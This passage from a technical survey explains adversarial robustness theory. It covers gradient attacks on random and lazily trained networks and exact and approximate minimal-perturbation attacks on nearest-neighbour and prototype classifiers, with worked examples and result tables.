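| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | ReLU | at least about d log² d, at most about exp(d^0.24) | one step |
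| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed depth | ReLU | every layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
| Montanari and Wu | one hidden layer | general | any width that grows with d | one step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | fixed depth, convolutional | smooth, excluding ReLU | channels at most double per layer | one step |

The theorem for convolutional networks also requires many positions and enough channels, and its guarantee holds with probability at least 95% for each input. Daniely had already proved in 2025 that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, without any limit on width, but that proof gave a larger distance from the input and no method for finding them.

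The depth has to stay fixed, at least for ReLU networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of suitable width gives nearly the same output for every input of norm 1, with probability at least 90%. Each layer shrinks the angle between inputs. In a very wide network, two opposite inputs are at right angles after one layer, about 71 degrees apart after two and 60 after three. These networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output without changing its sign. Every nonzero input therefore has the same label, and there are no adversarial examples.

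### Nearby, found and minimal

The theorems show that a gradient method reaches an adversarial example close to the input, but not that this example is the closest one. The step in Daniely and Mehalel's proof is deliberately longer than necessary, because its length depends on the upper limit a rather than the actual output. With a = 10 and an output of 1, the step is 20 times the first-order distance.

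Daniely and Mehalel call their distance "essentially the nearest possible" because of a comparison with a random linear classifier. With high probability, that classifier's boundary is at least a constant times ‖x‖/√d from x, and in about 92% of draws it is more than 0.1 · ‖x‖/√d away. No theorem that also covers this classifier could therefore guarantee an adversarial example at a distance of smaller order. But the comparison is with a different classifier, so it gives little information about how close the network's own nearest adversarial example is.

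The three conditions limit the optimality gap, although the paper doesn't derive this limit. In the example with a = 1 and C = 0.5, the output might be 0.8 and the gradient's length 0.6.

- Within a distance of 4, the gradient is never longer than 0.6 + 1/6, or about 0.767. No perturbation shorter than 0.8/0.767, or about 1.04, can change the label.
- Along the straight line, the slope is never below 0.6 − 1/6, or about 0.433. A search along that line changes the label by the time it reaches 0.8/0.433, or about 1.85.

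The conditions guarantee that such a search returns a perturbation at most twice as large as the minimal one. This factor approaches 1 as the network grows, because the gradient varies less within the ball. Bubeck et al. and Bartlett et al. also prove that the gradient barely changes near the input, so the same reasoning applies to their networks. The guarantee holds for most random draws of the weights, so it does not contradict the NP-hardness of finding the minimal perturbation in the worst case.

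### How large the networks have to be

The constants in these proofs are too loose for networks of ordinary size. For a network with one convolutional layer and a smooth version of ReLU whose slopes at r and −r add up to 1, Daniely and Mehalel's constants allow a step of up to about 29,500, but a CIFAR-10 image with pixels between 0 and 1 has a norm of at most 55. Even for one hidden layer, Bartlett and colleagues' proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, so the input needs more than 10⁷⁸⁰ features if the remaining constant is 1.

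The effect appears in much smaller networks. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks of each size on 100 random inputs each, looking for the shortest gradient step that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, and more than about 50 features and 50 hidden units, they found such a step for every input. Its average length hardly depended on the number of features or units. The pattern held with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks had to be larger before a step could change the output's sign for every input.

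### Networks that stay close to their random start

Training may change the weights of a very wide network only slightly, a case theorists call the lazy regime. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies this regime in ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units, where every unit's weight vector stays within a constant times 1/√m of its starting point.

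For a given input, with high probability over the starting weights, one gradient step of length again of order ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output for all such networks at once. This holds however the network was trained, so adversarial training doesn't help if the weights stay this close to their starting values. For any distribution of inputs, at least 90% of inputs are then misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying all the hidden weights by a positive constant doesn't change any label, so the result also covers any network that can be rescaled this way into the lazy regime.

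This result is relevant to a 2019 guarantee for adversarial training by Gao and colleagues, which assumed that a robust network exists near the random initialization. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be wrong, though the two settings differ in some details.

The width m must be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). For an MNIST image, which has d = 784 features, the lower limit is about 9 million units and the upper limit is only 141 times the constant. With a constant of 1, an input needs about 3 million features before any width satisfies both limits. The theorem explains why very wide, barely trained networks are fragile, but it doesn't directly cover the networks in most attack comparisons. Wang and colleagues also report that robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further.

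Some results from ordinarily trained networks agree with the predicted distance, though only loosely, because the theorems don't specify the constant. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and gradient descent found adversarial examples a few units away for most of the 1,000 images tested. DDN's average L2 perturbation of 0.150 on CIFAR-10 is also of the predicted order, because ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, which is at most 1.

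Networks trained to resist attacks behave differently from random ones. Bubeck and colleagues point out that training on one-step examples gives some robustness to one-step attacks, but attacks with several steps still succeed. Tjeng and colleagues found that even PGD succeeded less often on MNIST networks trained for provable robustness as the minimal distance approached the training budget. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

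Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove a different kind of guarantee for networks with one hidden layer. The usual losses are upper bounds on the error, so raising one need not cause a misclassification. For the PGD attack used in adversarial training, they instead reflect the loss about the origin, so that PGD maximises a lower bound on the error.

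Reflecting the logistic loss also moves its steep part. At a margin of 5, the slope's magnitude is about 0.007 for the ordinary loss and 0.993 for the reflected one, so the attack still has a strong gradient when the network is confident. With the reflected loss, Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD converges. Their guarantee for the whole training process holds for any width and any starting weights, but it assumes linearly separable data. PGD searches within a fixed perturbation budget, so its convergence doesn't guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

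### What carries over to other norms

The theorems measure distance in L2, but they rely on the network being nearly linear, which also gives an L-infinity result. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient of a random ReLU network is equally likely to point in any direction. If such a gradient has length 1, the absolute values of its entries add up to about 0.8√d, or 44 for 3,072 features. To lower an output of 1 to zero, a sign step has to move each feature by about 1/44, or 0.023. The step has an L2 length of about 1.25, so for large enough networks it stays inside the region where the gradient barely changes. One sign step therefore succeeds, and a search along its direction should come close to the L-infinity minimum.

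The L1 case doesn't follow in the same way. The largest of the 3,072 slopes is typically about 0.067, so changing the classification through that feature alone would take a move of about 15, while a typical feature has a size of about 1. The proofs don't establish that the network is nearly linear that far out. A gradient step with an L2 length of 1 has an L1 size of about 44, and no perturbation has an L1 size smaller than its L2 length. The L2 results therefore show only that the minimal L1 distance is between about 1 and 44.

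For L0, Daniely and Schacham cite Shamir and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, changing a few features is enough to fool a ReLU network. The 2019 method resembles the simplex algorithm for linear programs and doesn't limit how far each feature moves. Daniely and Schacham illustrate the problem with a linear classifier on d features whose weights are at most 1/√d in size and whose score is at least 1. With 3,072 features, an attack that changes only one has to move it by at least 55 to flip the label. If every feature has to stay between −1 and 1, each can lower the score by at most 2/√d, so the attack has to change at least 28 features.

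## The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, where the minimum can be computed

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1-NN, stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, usually by Euclidean distance. It has no weights to train, yet it labels about 97% of MNIST test digits correctly. An exact solver can find its minimal perturbations even when the classifier stores all 60,000 MNIST training images.

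### Cells, bisectors and a label with no slope

Each stored example has a Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to it than to any other stored example. The border between two cells lies on the bisector of their examples, which is the hyperplane halfway between the two examples. Each cell is therefore a convex polyhedron, and the decision boundary consists of the borders between cells with different labels.

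The label is constant inside a cell and jumps at the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere and PGD cannot use it. PGD can instead use a margin computed from distances, such as the squared distance to the nearest example of another class minus the squared distance to the nearest example of the input's own class. While those two examples stay the same, the terms quadratic in the input cancel and this margin is linear. The classifier is therefore piecewise linear, and the gradient at the input describes only the piece that contains it.

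Take an input at (0, 0). Its own class has stored examples at A = (0, 3) and B = (3, −2), and another class has one at C = (2, 3). A is nearest, at a distance of 3, while B and C are both about 3.61 away. To change the label, the perturbed input has to meet two conditions:

- It is at least as close to C as to A, so its first coordinate is at least 1.
- It is at least as close to C as to B, so its second coordinate is at least a fifth of its first.

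The nearest point where the label changes is (1, 0.2), where the two bisectors meet, so the minimal L2 distance is 1.02. The gradient at the input depends only on A and C. A step to their bisector ends at (1, 0), where B is the nearest example and the label is unchanged.

### Why the straight line fails

An obvious attack moves the input straight towards an example of another class, but this does not always find the smallest perturbation. In the example, moving towards C changes the label at (1, 1.5), a distance of 1.80, which is 77% more than necessary. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, an earlier paper by Sitawarin and Wagner claimed that the minimal perturbation always lies on such a line.

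The error has no upper limit. If we remove B and raise A and C together to height h, their bisector stays where it was, so the minimal perturbation is (1, 0), with length 1. The straight path to C crosses the bisector halfway, at (1, h/2). The perturbation to that point has length 1.80 when h is 3, about 5.1 when h is 10, and about 50 when h is 100.

B has to be removed because it would otherwise be the nearest example for most of the space below A and C. If B is kept and h is 10, the minimal distance is 4.0, and the straight path is only 27% longer.

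### One quadratic programme for each rival example

Wang and colleagues compute the minimum by solving a separate problem for each stored example of another class. Let x be the input, o the chosen example of another class, and s any stored example of the input's own class. The perturbed input must satisfy

‖x + δ − o‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − s‖² for every s.

Expanding both sides produces ‖δ‖² on each, and the two cancel. What remains is linear in δ:

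δ · (o − s) ≥ (‖x − o‖² − ‖x − s‖²) / 2.

For each choice of o, the attack minimises ½‖δ‖² subject to these constraints. This is a convex quadratic programme (a bowl-shaped quadratic objective with linear constraints), which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. The smallest of these solutions is the minimal perturbation.

A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but it can have exponentially many pieces, whereas the number of programmes here is at most the number of stored examples. The method also avoids constructing the Voronoi diagram, because each programme needs only the inequalities that define a cell, not a list of its corners. The worst-case complexity of constructing the diagram for n examples in d dimensions grows as n^(d/2), which is n^392 for images with 784 pixels.

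### Lower bounds from the dual

Each quadratic programme has a dual problem, which gives lower bounds on the same distance. It assigns a multiplier λ of at least zero to each constraint. Write g for the right-hand side of a constraint. For any choice of multipliers,

(the sum of λ · g) − ½‖the sum of λ · (o − s)‖²

is at most half the squared length of any δ that meets the constraints. Half-finished calculations are therefore still useful. Any feasible δ gives an upper bound, and any set of multipliers gives a lower bound for its programme. At the optimum the two agree, provided that o doesn't coincide with an example of the input's own class.

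Using one multiplier at a time gives a lower bound, g / ‖o − s‖, which is the distance from the input to the bisector of o and s. To reach o's side, an attack must cross the bisector between o and every s in the input's own class, so the largest of these distances is a lower bound for o. The smallest bound over all o is a lower bound for the classifier. In the example, the input is at distance 1 from the bisector of A and C and lies on the bisector of B and C, so the bound is 1, about 2% below the true minimum.

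Wang and colleagues improve the multipliers one at a time, always choosing the one with the steepest slope. In the example, the method takes these steps:

1. Raising A's multiplier to 0.5 moves δ from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The lower bound is 1.
2. This δ violates B's constraint. Raising B's multiplier to 0.038 moves δ to (0.962, 0.192), and the bound rises to 1.0190.
3. A's constraint is now slightly violated. Raising its multiplier to 0.519 moves δ to (1, 0.192). The bound is 1.0198, equal to the minimum to four decimal places.

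The method suits 1-NN because few constraints affect the solution. In a test on 100 MNIST programmes, only about 50 of several thousand multipliers were above zero on average.

### From 54,000 programmes to two or three

For an MNIST test image, about 54,000 training images belong to other classes, and each has its own programme. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one programme with 6,000 constraints. At that rate, solving all the programmes for a single test image would take more than 12 days.

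Wang and colleagues solve the programmes in order of distance, starting with the nearest image from another class. Once they have one solution, they can skip any programme whose simple lower bound is larger than the best perturbation so far. For example, if the best perturbation has length 1.5 and the input is 1.7 from one of o's bisectors, o cannot give a better answer. They solved 2.53 programmes per image on average, compared with about 25 without the sorting.

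A second test removes constraints within a programme. The constraint for s can be dropped if s is further from the input than o and the best perturbation is too small to reach their bisector, because the constraint will then hold anyway.

### Other norms

The constraints come from the classifier's Euclidean distance, so they stay linear whichever norm measures the perturbation. Only the objective changes, and L1 and L-infinity turn each quadratic programme into a linear one:

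- For L-infinity, minimise v, subject to every δ_i lying between −v and v.
- For L1, minimise the sum of the t_i, subject to each δ_i lying between −t_i and t_i.

In the example, (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.7) both attain the minimal L-infinity distance of 1. Only (1, 0.2) attains the minimal L1 distance of 1.2.

If the classifier itself measures distance in a norm other than ℓ2, the bisectors are no longer flat and the problem can become much harder. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) works out the complexity of finding the exact minimum perturbation when features are kept between 0 and 1.

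| Distance used by the classifier | L1 perturbation | L2 perturbation | L-infinity perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| L2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| L-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are therefore not easy in general. The Euclidean version is easy under all three norms because its cells have flat sides.

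### How far the attacks fall short

Wang and colleagues compared attacks with the exact minimum perturbation on 100 correctly classified test images from each of two datasets. The table gives the average L2 sizes of the perturbations.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Best of the 10 nearest programmes | 1.491 | 1.128 |
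| Nearest programme only | 1.530 | 1.142 |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed substitute | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight line, best of 10 examples | 1.755 | 1.413 |
| Straight line, one example | 1.851 | 1.446 |
| Straight line to a class mean | 4.561 | 4.179 |

The gradient attack's average perturbation was 8% above the minimum on MNIST and 12% above it on Fashion-MNIST. The straight-line attack with one example was 24% and 28% above it. Solving only the nearest programme came within 3% of the minimum on both datasets and took about a quarter of the gradient attack's time. The exact method took slightly longer than the gradient attack on the 100 MNIST images (178 seconds compared with 164) and less time on Fashion-MNIST.

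Voráček and Hein point out that these minima are computed without limiting pixels to their valid range, so some of the perturbed images may not be valid. Adding this range as a box constraint keeps the programmes quadratic or linear, and may increase the minimal distance but cannot reduce it.

### What the smoothed substitute changes

The substitute comes from Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. Instead of copying the nearest example's label, it lets every stored example vote, with a weight of

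e to the power −(squared distance from the input to the example).

A class's score is its share of the total weight. The scores are differentiable, and Papernot and colleagues used them to attack the classifier with the fast gradient sign method. They wanted to know whether adversarial examples for one classifier also fool others, so they had no reason to look for small perturbations. In one experiment they moved every pixel by 0.25, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 7 for an MNIST image before clipping.

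The substitute's boundary differs slightly from the classifier's. At (1, 0.2) in the example, A, B and C are equally far away, so they have equal weights and the input's own class still has two thirds of the vote. The closest point where the substitute changes its label is about (1.04, 0.41), at a distance of 1.11 from the input. An attack that found the substitute's smallest perturbation exactly would therefore return one 9% larger than the classifier's minimum, unless it also checked the classifier's label along the way.

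Multiplying the squared distances by a large constant brings the two boundaries closer together. It also pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, where the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can vanish, as it can with an overconfident network.

### Searching region by region

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general exact attack. It works on any classifier that divides the input space into convex polyhedra and gives each a single label, such as a decision tree. For every polyhedron whose label differs from the input's, the attack solves a convex programme to find the point in it closest to the input, then returns the closest of these points. The paper proves that this gives the minimal perturbation under L1, L2 and L-infinity, in time proportional to the number of polyhedra times a polynomial in the number of constraints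 and features.

For 1-NN, the polyhedra are the Voronoi cells. A cell's constraints compare o with every other stored example, whereas the quadratic programmes compare it only with examples of the input's own class. Both give the same answer, because if the best point for o is nearer to a third example, also outside the input's class, its label has still changed.

A faster version searches only the cells of the nearest examples from other classes. Yang and colleagues report that searching 50 regions is enough for a good attack. Across nine datasets, the faster version's average distances for 1-NN were at most about 4% above the exact ones.

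The gradient attack did much worse here than in the MNIST results above. The table shows average L-infinity distances for four of the nine datasets. The two image datasets each contain only two classes, and principal component analysis had reduced their images to 25 features.

| Dataset | Exact | Straight line | PGD on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.070 | 0.161 | 0.262 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.187 |
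| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.165 |
| Half-moons | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.102 |

PGD's perturbations were 3.7 times as large as necessary on the MNIST pair, and between 1.5 and 6.4 times as large across all nine datasets. The straight line did better than PGD on eight of the nine.

One likely reason is the scale of the distances. Squared distances between MNIST images in pixel space are large. An example at a squared distance of 30 has about 22,000 times the weight of one at 40, so the nearest example almost entirely determines the substitute's output. With a few features between 0 and 1, squared distances might be 0.1 and 0.2, giving weights of 0.90 and 0.82. The substitute then averages over much of the training set, and its boundary is quite different from that of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. The two experiments also used different norms and different tuning, so the scale may not account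 for the whole difference.

### Prototypes instead of stored examples

A nearest-prototype classifier uses the same rule as 1-NN but learns a smaller set of labelled points, called prototypes. The exact methods for 1-NN apply to it without change. Voráček and Hein used 4,000 prototypes for MNIST instead of the 60,000 training images.

A simpler bound needs only two distances. Saralajew and colleagues proved in 2020 that no perturbation smaller than

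(distance to the nearest prototype of another class − distance to the nearest prototype of the input's class) / 2

can change the label, if the same norm measures the distances and the perturbation. Moving the input by t brings it at most t closer to one prototype and takes it at most t further from the other, so the gap closes by at most 2t. Voráček and Hein extend the bound to any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

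In the example, the two distances are 3.61 and 3, and the bound is only 0.30. The distance to the bisector is the same bound multiplied by

(sum of the two distances) / (distance between the two prototypes).

By the triangle inequality, this factor is at least 1. Here it is 6.61/2, or 3.3, and multiplying 0.30 by it gives the bisector bound of 1. The factor is large when the two prototypes are close together and the input is far from both. Voráček and Hein prove that the bisector bound is also at least as good in the other norms, provided the classifier and the perturbation use the same norm.

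Using the simpler bound, Saralajew and colleagues certified a robust accuracy of 34.4% for an MNIST classifier at an L2 budget of 1.58. Voráček and Hein computed the exact figure for the same type of classifier, which was 67.1%.

They also give a test for when the bisector bound is exact. The bound comes from one pair of prototypes, and the closest point on their bisector attains it. If that point is at least as close to the rival prototype as to every prototype of the input's class, moving the input there is a minimal perturbation and no programme is needed. The point (1, 0) in the example fails the test because B is closer to it than the rival prototype is. On their MNIST classifier, 44% of correctly classified images passed the test under L1, 33% under L2 and 21% under L-infinity. The full calculation took between half a second and 1.3 seconds per image.

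The bounds can be computed quickly enough to use in training, where gradient ascent moves the prototypes to increase the bounds as a defence against attacks.

Gradients can also help an attacker if the attack uses distances instead of labels. Voráček and Hein studied prototype classifiers based on L-infinity distance, for which computing the exact minimum perturbation is NP-hard. They used the negative distance to each class's nearest prototype as its logit and ran AutoAttack. With perturbations of up to 0.3, their classifier kept 78.86% accuracy under attack, and they could certify 78.68%, so the attack missed vulnerable images making up at most 0.2% of the test set. The label's lack of a gradient clearly didn't make the classifier hard to attack, though AutoAttack includes a random search, so gradients may not account for all of its success.

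### Is 1-NN more robust than a network?

Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The figures are error rates.

| Dataset and classifier | Unmodified images | Under attack | Not proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
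| Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

The 1-NN figures are exact, while the network's come from PGD, which can miss adversarial examples, so a stronger attack could only widen the gap. The 100% in the last column means only that the verifier could not prove any image robust.

A more serious problem is that the network was not trained against attacks. When the same architecture is trained for provable robustness, its error at this budget is provably at most 5.82% on MNIST and 34.53% on Fashion-MNIST, well below the errors of 1-NN. The comparison supports the claim that 1-NN is more robust than an ordinary network on MNIST, but not that it is more robust than networks in general. Wang and colleagues don't call 1-NN the better model, and they note that it classifies poorly on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10.

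The comparison also slightly understates the robustness of 1-NN, because its test allowed invalid pixel values. With the pixel range enforced, Voráček and Hein certified at least 78.3% robust accuracy for 1-NN at the same budget, an error of at most 21.7%. Enforcing the range probably explains most of the difference from 27.06%.

They also compared 1-NN with a network trained for certified robustness under several norms at once. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is proved and the upper one comes from an attack.

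| MNIST accuracy | L1, budget 1 | L2, budget 0.3 | L-infinity, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | at least 95.0% | 93.6% | at least 78.3% |
| Learned L2 prototypes | 96.2% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Network | 79.2–93.6% | 89.6–93.8% | 87.6% |

So 1-NN is more robust than this network under L1, and the network is more robust than the learned prototypes under L-infinity. The L2 comparison between 1-NN and the network is undecided.

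At the larger L2 budget of 1.58, 1-NN's exact robust accuracy falls to 47.3%, below the certified accuracy of four of the five deterministically certified networks in Voráček and Hein's comparison. Their learned prototypes have a guaranteed robust accuracy of 73.0%, higher than any of the five networks can certify. The best of those networks has a certified accuracy of 62.8%, and its accuracy under attack is 81.9%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so it could be higher or lower than the prototypes'.

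### The CIFAR-10 comparison

*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) splits CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and compares 1-NN with networks trained by TRADES, a leading adversarial training method. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 under L-infinity and 1.74 under L2. On test images, 1-NN beat every version of TRADES under L2 and roughly matched the best one under L-infinity. One of those versions had been trained against both norms, so unfamiliarity with L2 attacks doesn't fully explain the L2 result.

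That objection does apply to their second experiment. It used 69 published CIFAR-10 networks, all trained against L-infinity attacks, and 1-NN beat almost all of them under L2. The L2 budget was 1.74, about three and a half times the usual one. It allows some perturbations that are very different from those in training, such as changing a single feature from 0 to 1, although Hagai and Weiss describe the L2 perturbations as only slightly different. The experiment shows that L-infinity training gives little protection at this distance, but not how 1-NN would compare with networks trained for L2.

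Both experiments tested networks mainly with one version of APGD, which again can overstate their robustness but not understate it. Hagai and Weiss say they can compute robust accuracy exactly for 1-NN, but their theorem gives the same radius as Saralajew's two-distance bound, which was 0.30 in the worked example when the true distance was 1.02. If their figures use that radius, they understate how robust 1-NN is.

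They also report that 1-NN has 100% robust accuracy on its training images, while none of the networks exceeded 40% under L2. The 1-NN result follows directly from storing the images. Each training image is at distance zero from a stored example with the right label, so the prediction stays correct for any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest image of another class. On unmodified test images, 1-NN was the least accurate classifier in the comparison.

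### When a network supplies the distances

1-NN and prototype classifiers do badly on CIFAR-10 because pixel distances are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. A common remedy is to pass each image through a network and compare the outputs, called embeddings. Voráček and Hein did this with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. Accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images rose to 80.3%, and they certified 40.5% of them against perturbations measured by LPIPS itself.

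Those guarantees did not carry over to pixels. Under L-infinity attacks, accuracy was 49% at a budget of 1/255, 23% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) explain in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that a network can turn a tiny change in the input into a very large change in the embedding, so a safe distance between embeddings does not guarantee a safe distance between inputs.

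If the network never stretches distances by more than a factor L near the input, a safe radius of ε in the embedding becomes a safe radius of ε/L in the input. With ε = 2 and L = 4, for example, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the label. Khan and colleagues train networks to stay within such a limit by adding random noise to the training images and penalising excessive stretching. On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of up to 0.20, while nearly all the models without the limit failed. But this training checks the stretching only in randomly sampled directions, so ε/L is an estimate and not a certified lower bound.

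## Larger k and learned features, where attacks use a substitute

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN, gives an input the label that most of its k closest stored examples have. With k = 1, solving one quadratic programme per rival example finds the minimal perturbation. With a larger k, the label changes only when several rival examples are among the k nearest, and there are usually too many combinations of examples to check. Most attacks therefore run gradient descent on a differentiable substitute for the classifier.

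### Why exact search breaks down

Suppose inputs have one feature and no box constraint. The input is at 0, its own class has stored examples at −0.5 and 0.5, and another class has examples at 2 and 4. With k = 1, the label changes at 1.25, halfway between 0.5 and 2. With k = 3, the input's own class still has two of the three votes at that point. The label changes only at 1.75, where the example at 4 becomes closer than the one at −0.5 and gives the other class its second vote.

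An order-k Voronoi cell is a region in which the same k examples are the nearest. There are n choose k ways to pick k examples from n stored examples. For n = 2,000, that is 2,000 sets when k = 1, about 1.3 billion when k = 3 and about 265 trillion when k = 5. Many of these sets have no cell, because no point has exactly those examples as its nearest, but in the worst case the number of cells grows as fast as n choose k. Each cell can have up to k(n − k) faces, which is 9,975 for n = 2,000 and k = 5.

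The cells with the wrong label can be combined into larger regions. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) do this for two classes and odd k in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. To change the label, an attack must move the input to a point where (k + 1)/2 examples from the other class are closer than all but (k − 1)/2 examples from its own class. For each choice of these examples from the two classes, the conditions on the perturbation are linear, and a quadratic programme finds the smallest perturbation that meets them. For any fixed k, the total time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with k. With 1,000 examples in each class, k = 3 gives about 500 million programmes. At a millisecond each, they would take nearly six days for one input, and those for k = 5 would take about 2,600 years.

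A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when k is part of the input and that, under a widely believed assumption, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must depend on k. Their proof converts the problem of finding k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other into the problem of attacking a classifier with 2k − 1 neighbours, where k votes are a majority. Each node becomes a vector, with connected nodes slightly closer together than unconnected ones.

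### An interval that stays open

Wang and colleagues, who solved the 1-NN case exactly, can compute only upper and lower bounds for larger k. For the upper bound, their attack picks (k + 1)/2 nearby examples of another class and finds the smallest perturbation that makes them the nearest to the input. It then drops the constraints for (k − 1)/2 examples of the input's own class that prevented a smaller perturbation, and solves again.

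The lower bound needs no programme at all:

1. For each rival example, compute the input's distance to its bisector with every example of the input's own class.
2. Drop the (k − 1)/2 largest of these distances, because the attack may leave that many examples in place, and keep the next largest.
3. Sort the results for all rivals and take the (k + 1)/2-th smallest, because the attack needs that many rivals.

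On the number line with k = 3, the rival at 2 has bisectors at 1.25 and 0.75, so the second step keeps 0.75. The rival at 4 has bisectors at 2.25 and 1.75, so the step keeps 1.75. The second smallest result is 1.75, which equals the minimal distance. With many features the bound is usually looser, because it is computed from each bisector separately, while a real perturbation has to cross several at once.

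Wang and colleagues tested both bounds on 100 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8. The table gives average L2 distances.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.193 | 2.183 |
| Quadratic-programme attack | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.636 | 3.786 |
| Straight line to a nearby cluster | 2.894 | 3.718 | 3.903 | 4.085 | 4.173 |

The attack's average is 10% above the lower bound at k = 1 and 73% above it at k = 9, so the average minimal distance at k = 9 could be anywhere from 2.183 to 3.786. Wang and colleagues call the bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but not for k = 9. The attack's average rises with k while the lower bound falls slightly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger k makes the classifier more robust.

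### The 2019 attack: a soft threshold

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, gave up the exact geometry and built a loss that gradient descent can follow. Their attack chooses the class whose average image is closest to the input, and then the m stored examples of that class that are closest to the input. These are the guide samples. The attack moves the input towards them by minimising

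the sum over the guide samples of σ(distance to the guide sample − η).

Here σ is a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and η is a threshold distance. Because k-NN counts votes, bringing an example closer changes nothing once it is among the k nearest. The sigmoid imitates this by levelling off on both sides of η. A plain sum of distances would be a poor substitute because it would keep changing as the example came closer.

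Ideally, η would be the distance from the perturbed input to its k-th nearest neighbour. Finding this distance at every step takes a lot of computation, so the 2019 attack fixes η in advance at the average distance from a training example to its k-th nearest neighbour. It also keeps the same guide samples throughout.

On MNIST, the L2 version of the attack cut the accuracy of pixel-based k-NN from 95.7% to 9.9%, with an average perturbation of 6.57. Moving each image directly towards the average of another class cut accuracy to 5.9%, but needed an average perturbation of 8.61. Under L-infinity, with a budget of 0.2, accuracy was still 85.1%. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that this budget may be too small and that L-infinity is a poor fit for a Euclidean classifier. They write that they did little to tune the attack and that their penalty setting could make perturbations larger than necessary.

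The sigmoid can also stall the attack. With the steepness they used, its slope for a guide sample 1.5 beyond the threshold is about 1% of its slope at the threshold, and for one 3 beyond it is about 0.0025%. Such samples add almost nothing to the gradient, although they may be the ones the attack needs to move the input towards.

### The 2020 attack: a moving threshold

In their 2020 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU and minimised

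the sum over the guide samples of max(w · (squared distance − η²) + Δ, 0), plus c‖δ‖².

Here w is 1 for a guide sample of another class and −1 for one of the input's own class, so the loss pulls guide samples of other classes inside the threshold and pushes those of the input's own class out. The small constant Δ prevents ties. A distant guide sample now has a large slope instead of a tiny one. As in the Carlini and Wagner attack, a binary search sets c.

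The other changes keep the substitute close to the real classifier as the input moves:

- Every 20 steps in the main test, the attack recomputes η and chooses new guide samples.
- Half of the guide samples are now the nearest examples of the input's own class, which the 2019 version ignored.
- The attack starts once near the original input and then again from several nearby examples of other classes.
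- It regularly checks the classifier's real label and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

The last of these matters because the loss can stay above zero after the majority vote has changed. On the number line with k = 3, the label has already changed at 1.8, but the example at 0.5 is still the second nearest. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps moving the input away from that example, although its single vote no longer affects the result. An attack that waited for the loss to reach zero would move the input farther than it needs to.

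### How close the 2020 attack comes

Sitawarin and Wagner compared their attacks with Yang and colleagues' region search on MNIST images of 3s and 5s, using 1,000 stored images per class and all 784 pixels. The approximate region search examined only 50 cells per image. The table gives average L2 distances, with running times in brackets.

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact region search | 2.475 (30 hours) | – | – |
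| Approximate region search | 2.475 (2 hours) | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.247 (44 hours) |
| 2019 gradient attack | 3.434 (1 minute) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 3.976 (1 minute) |
| 2020 gradient attack | 2.748 (5 minutes) | 2.967 (5 minutes) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

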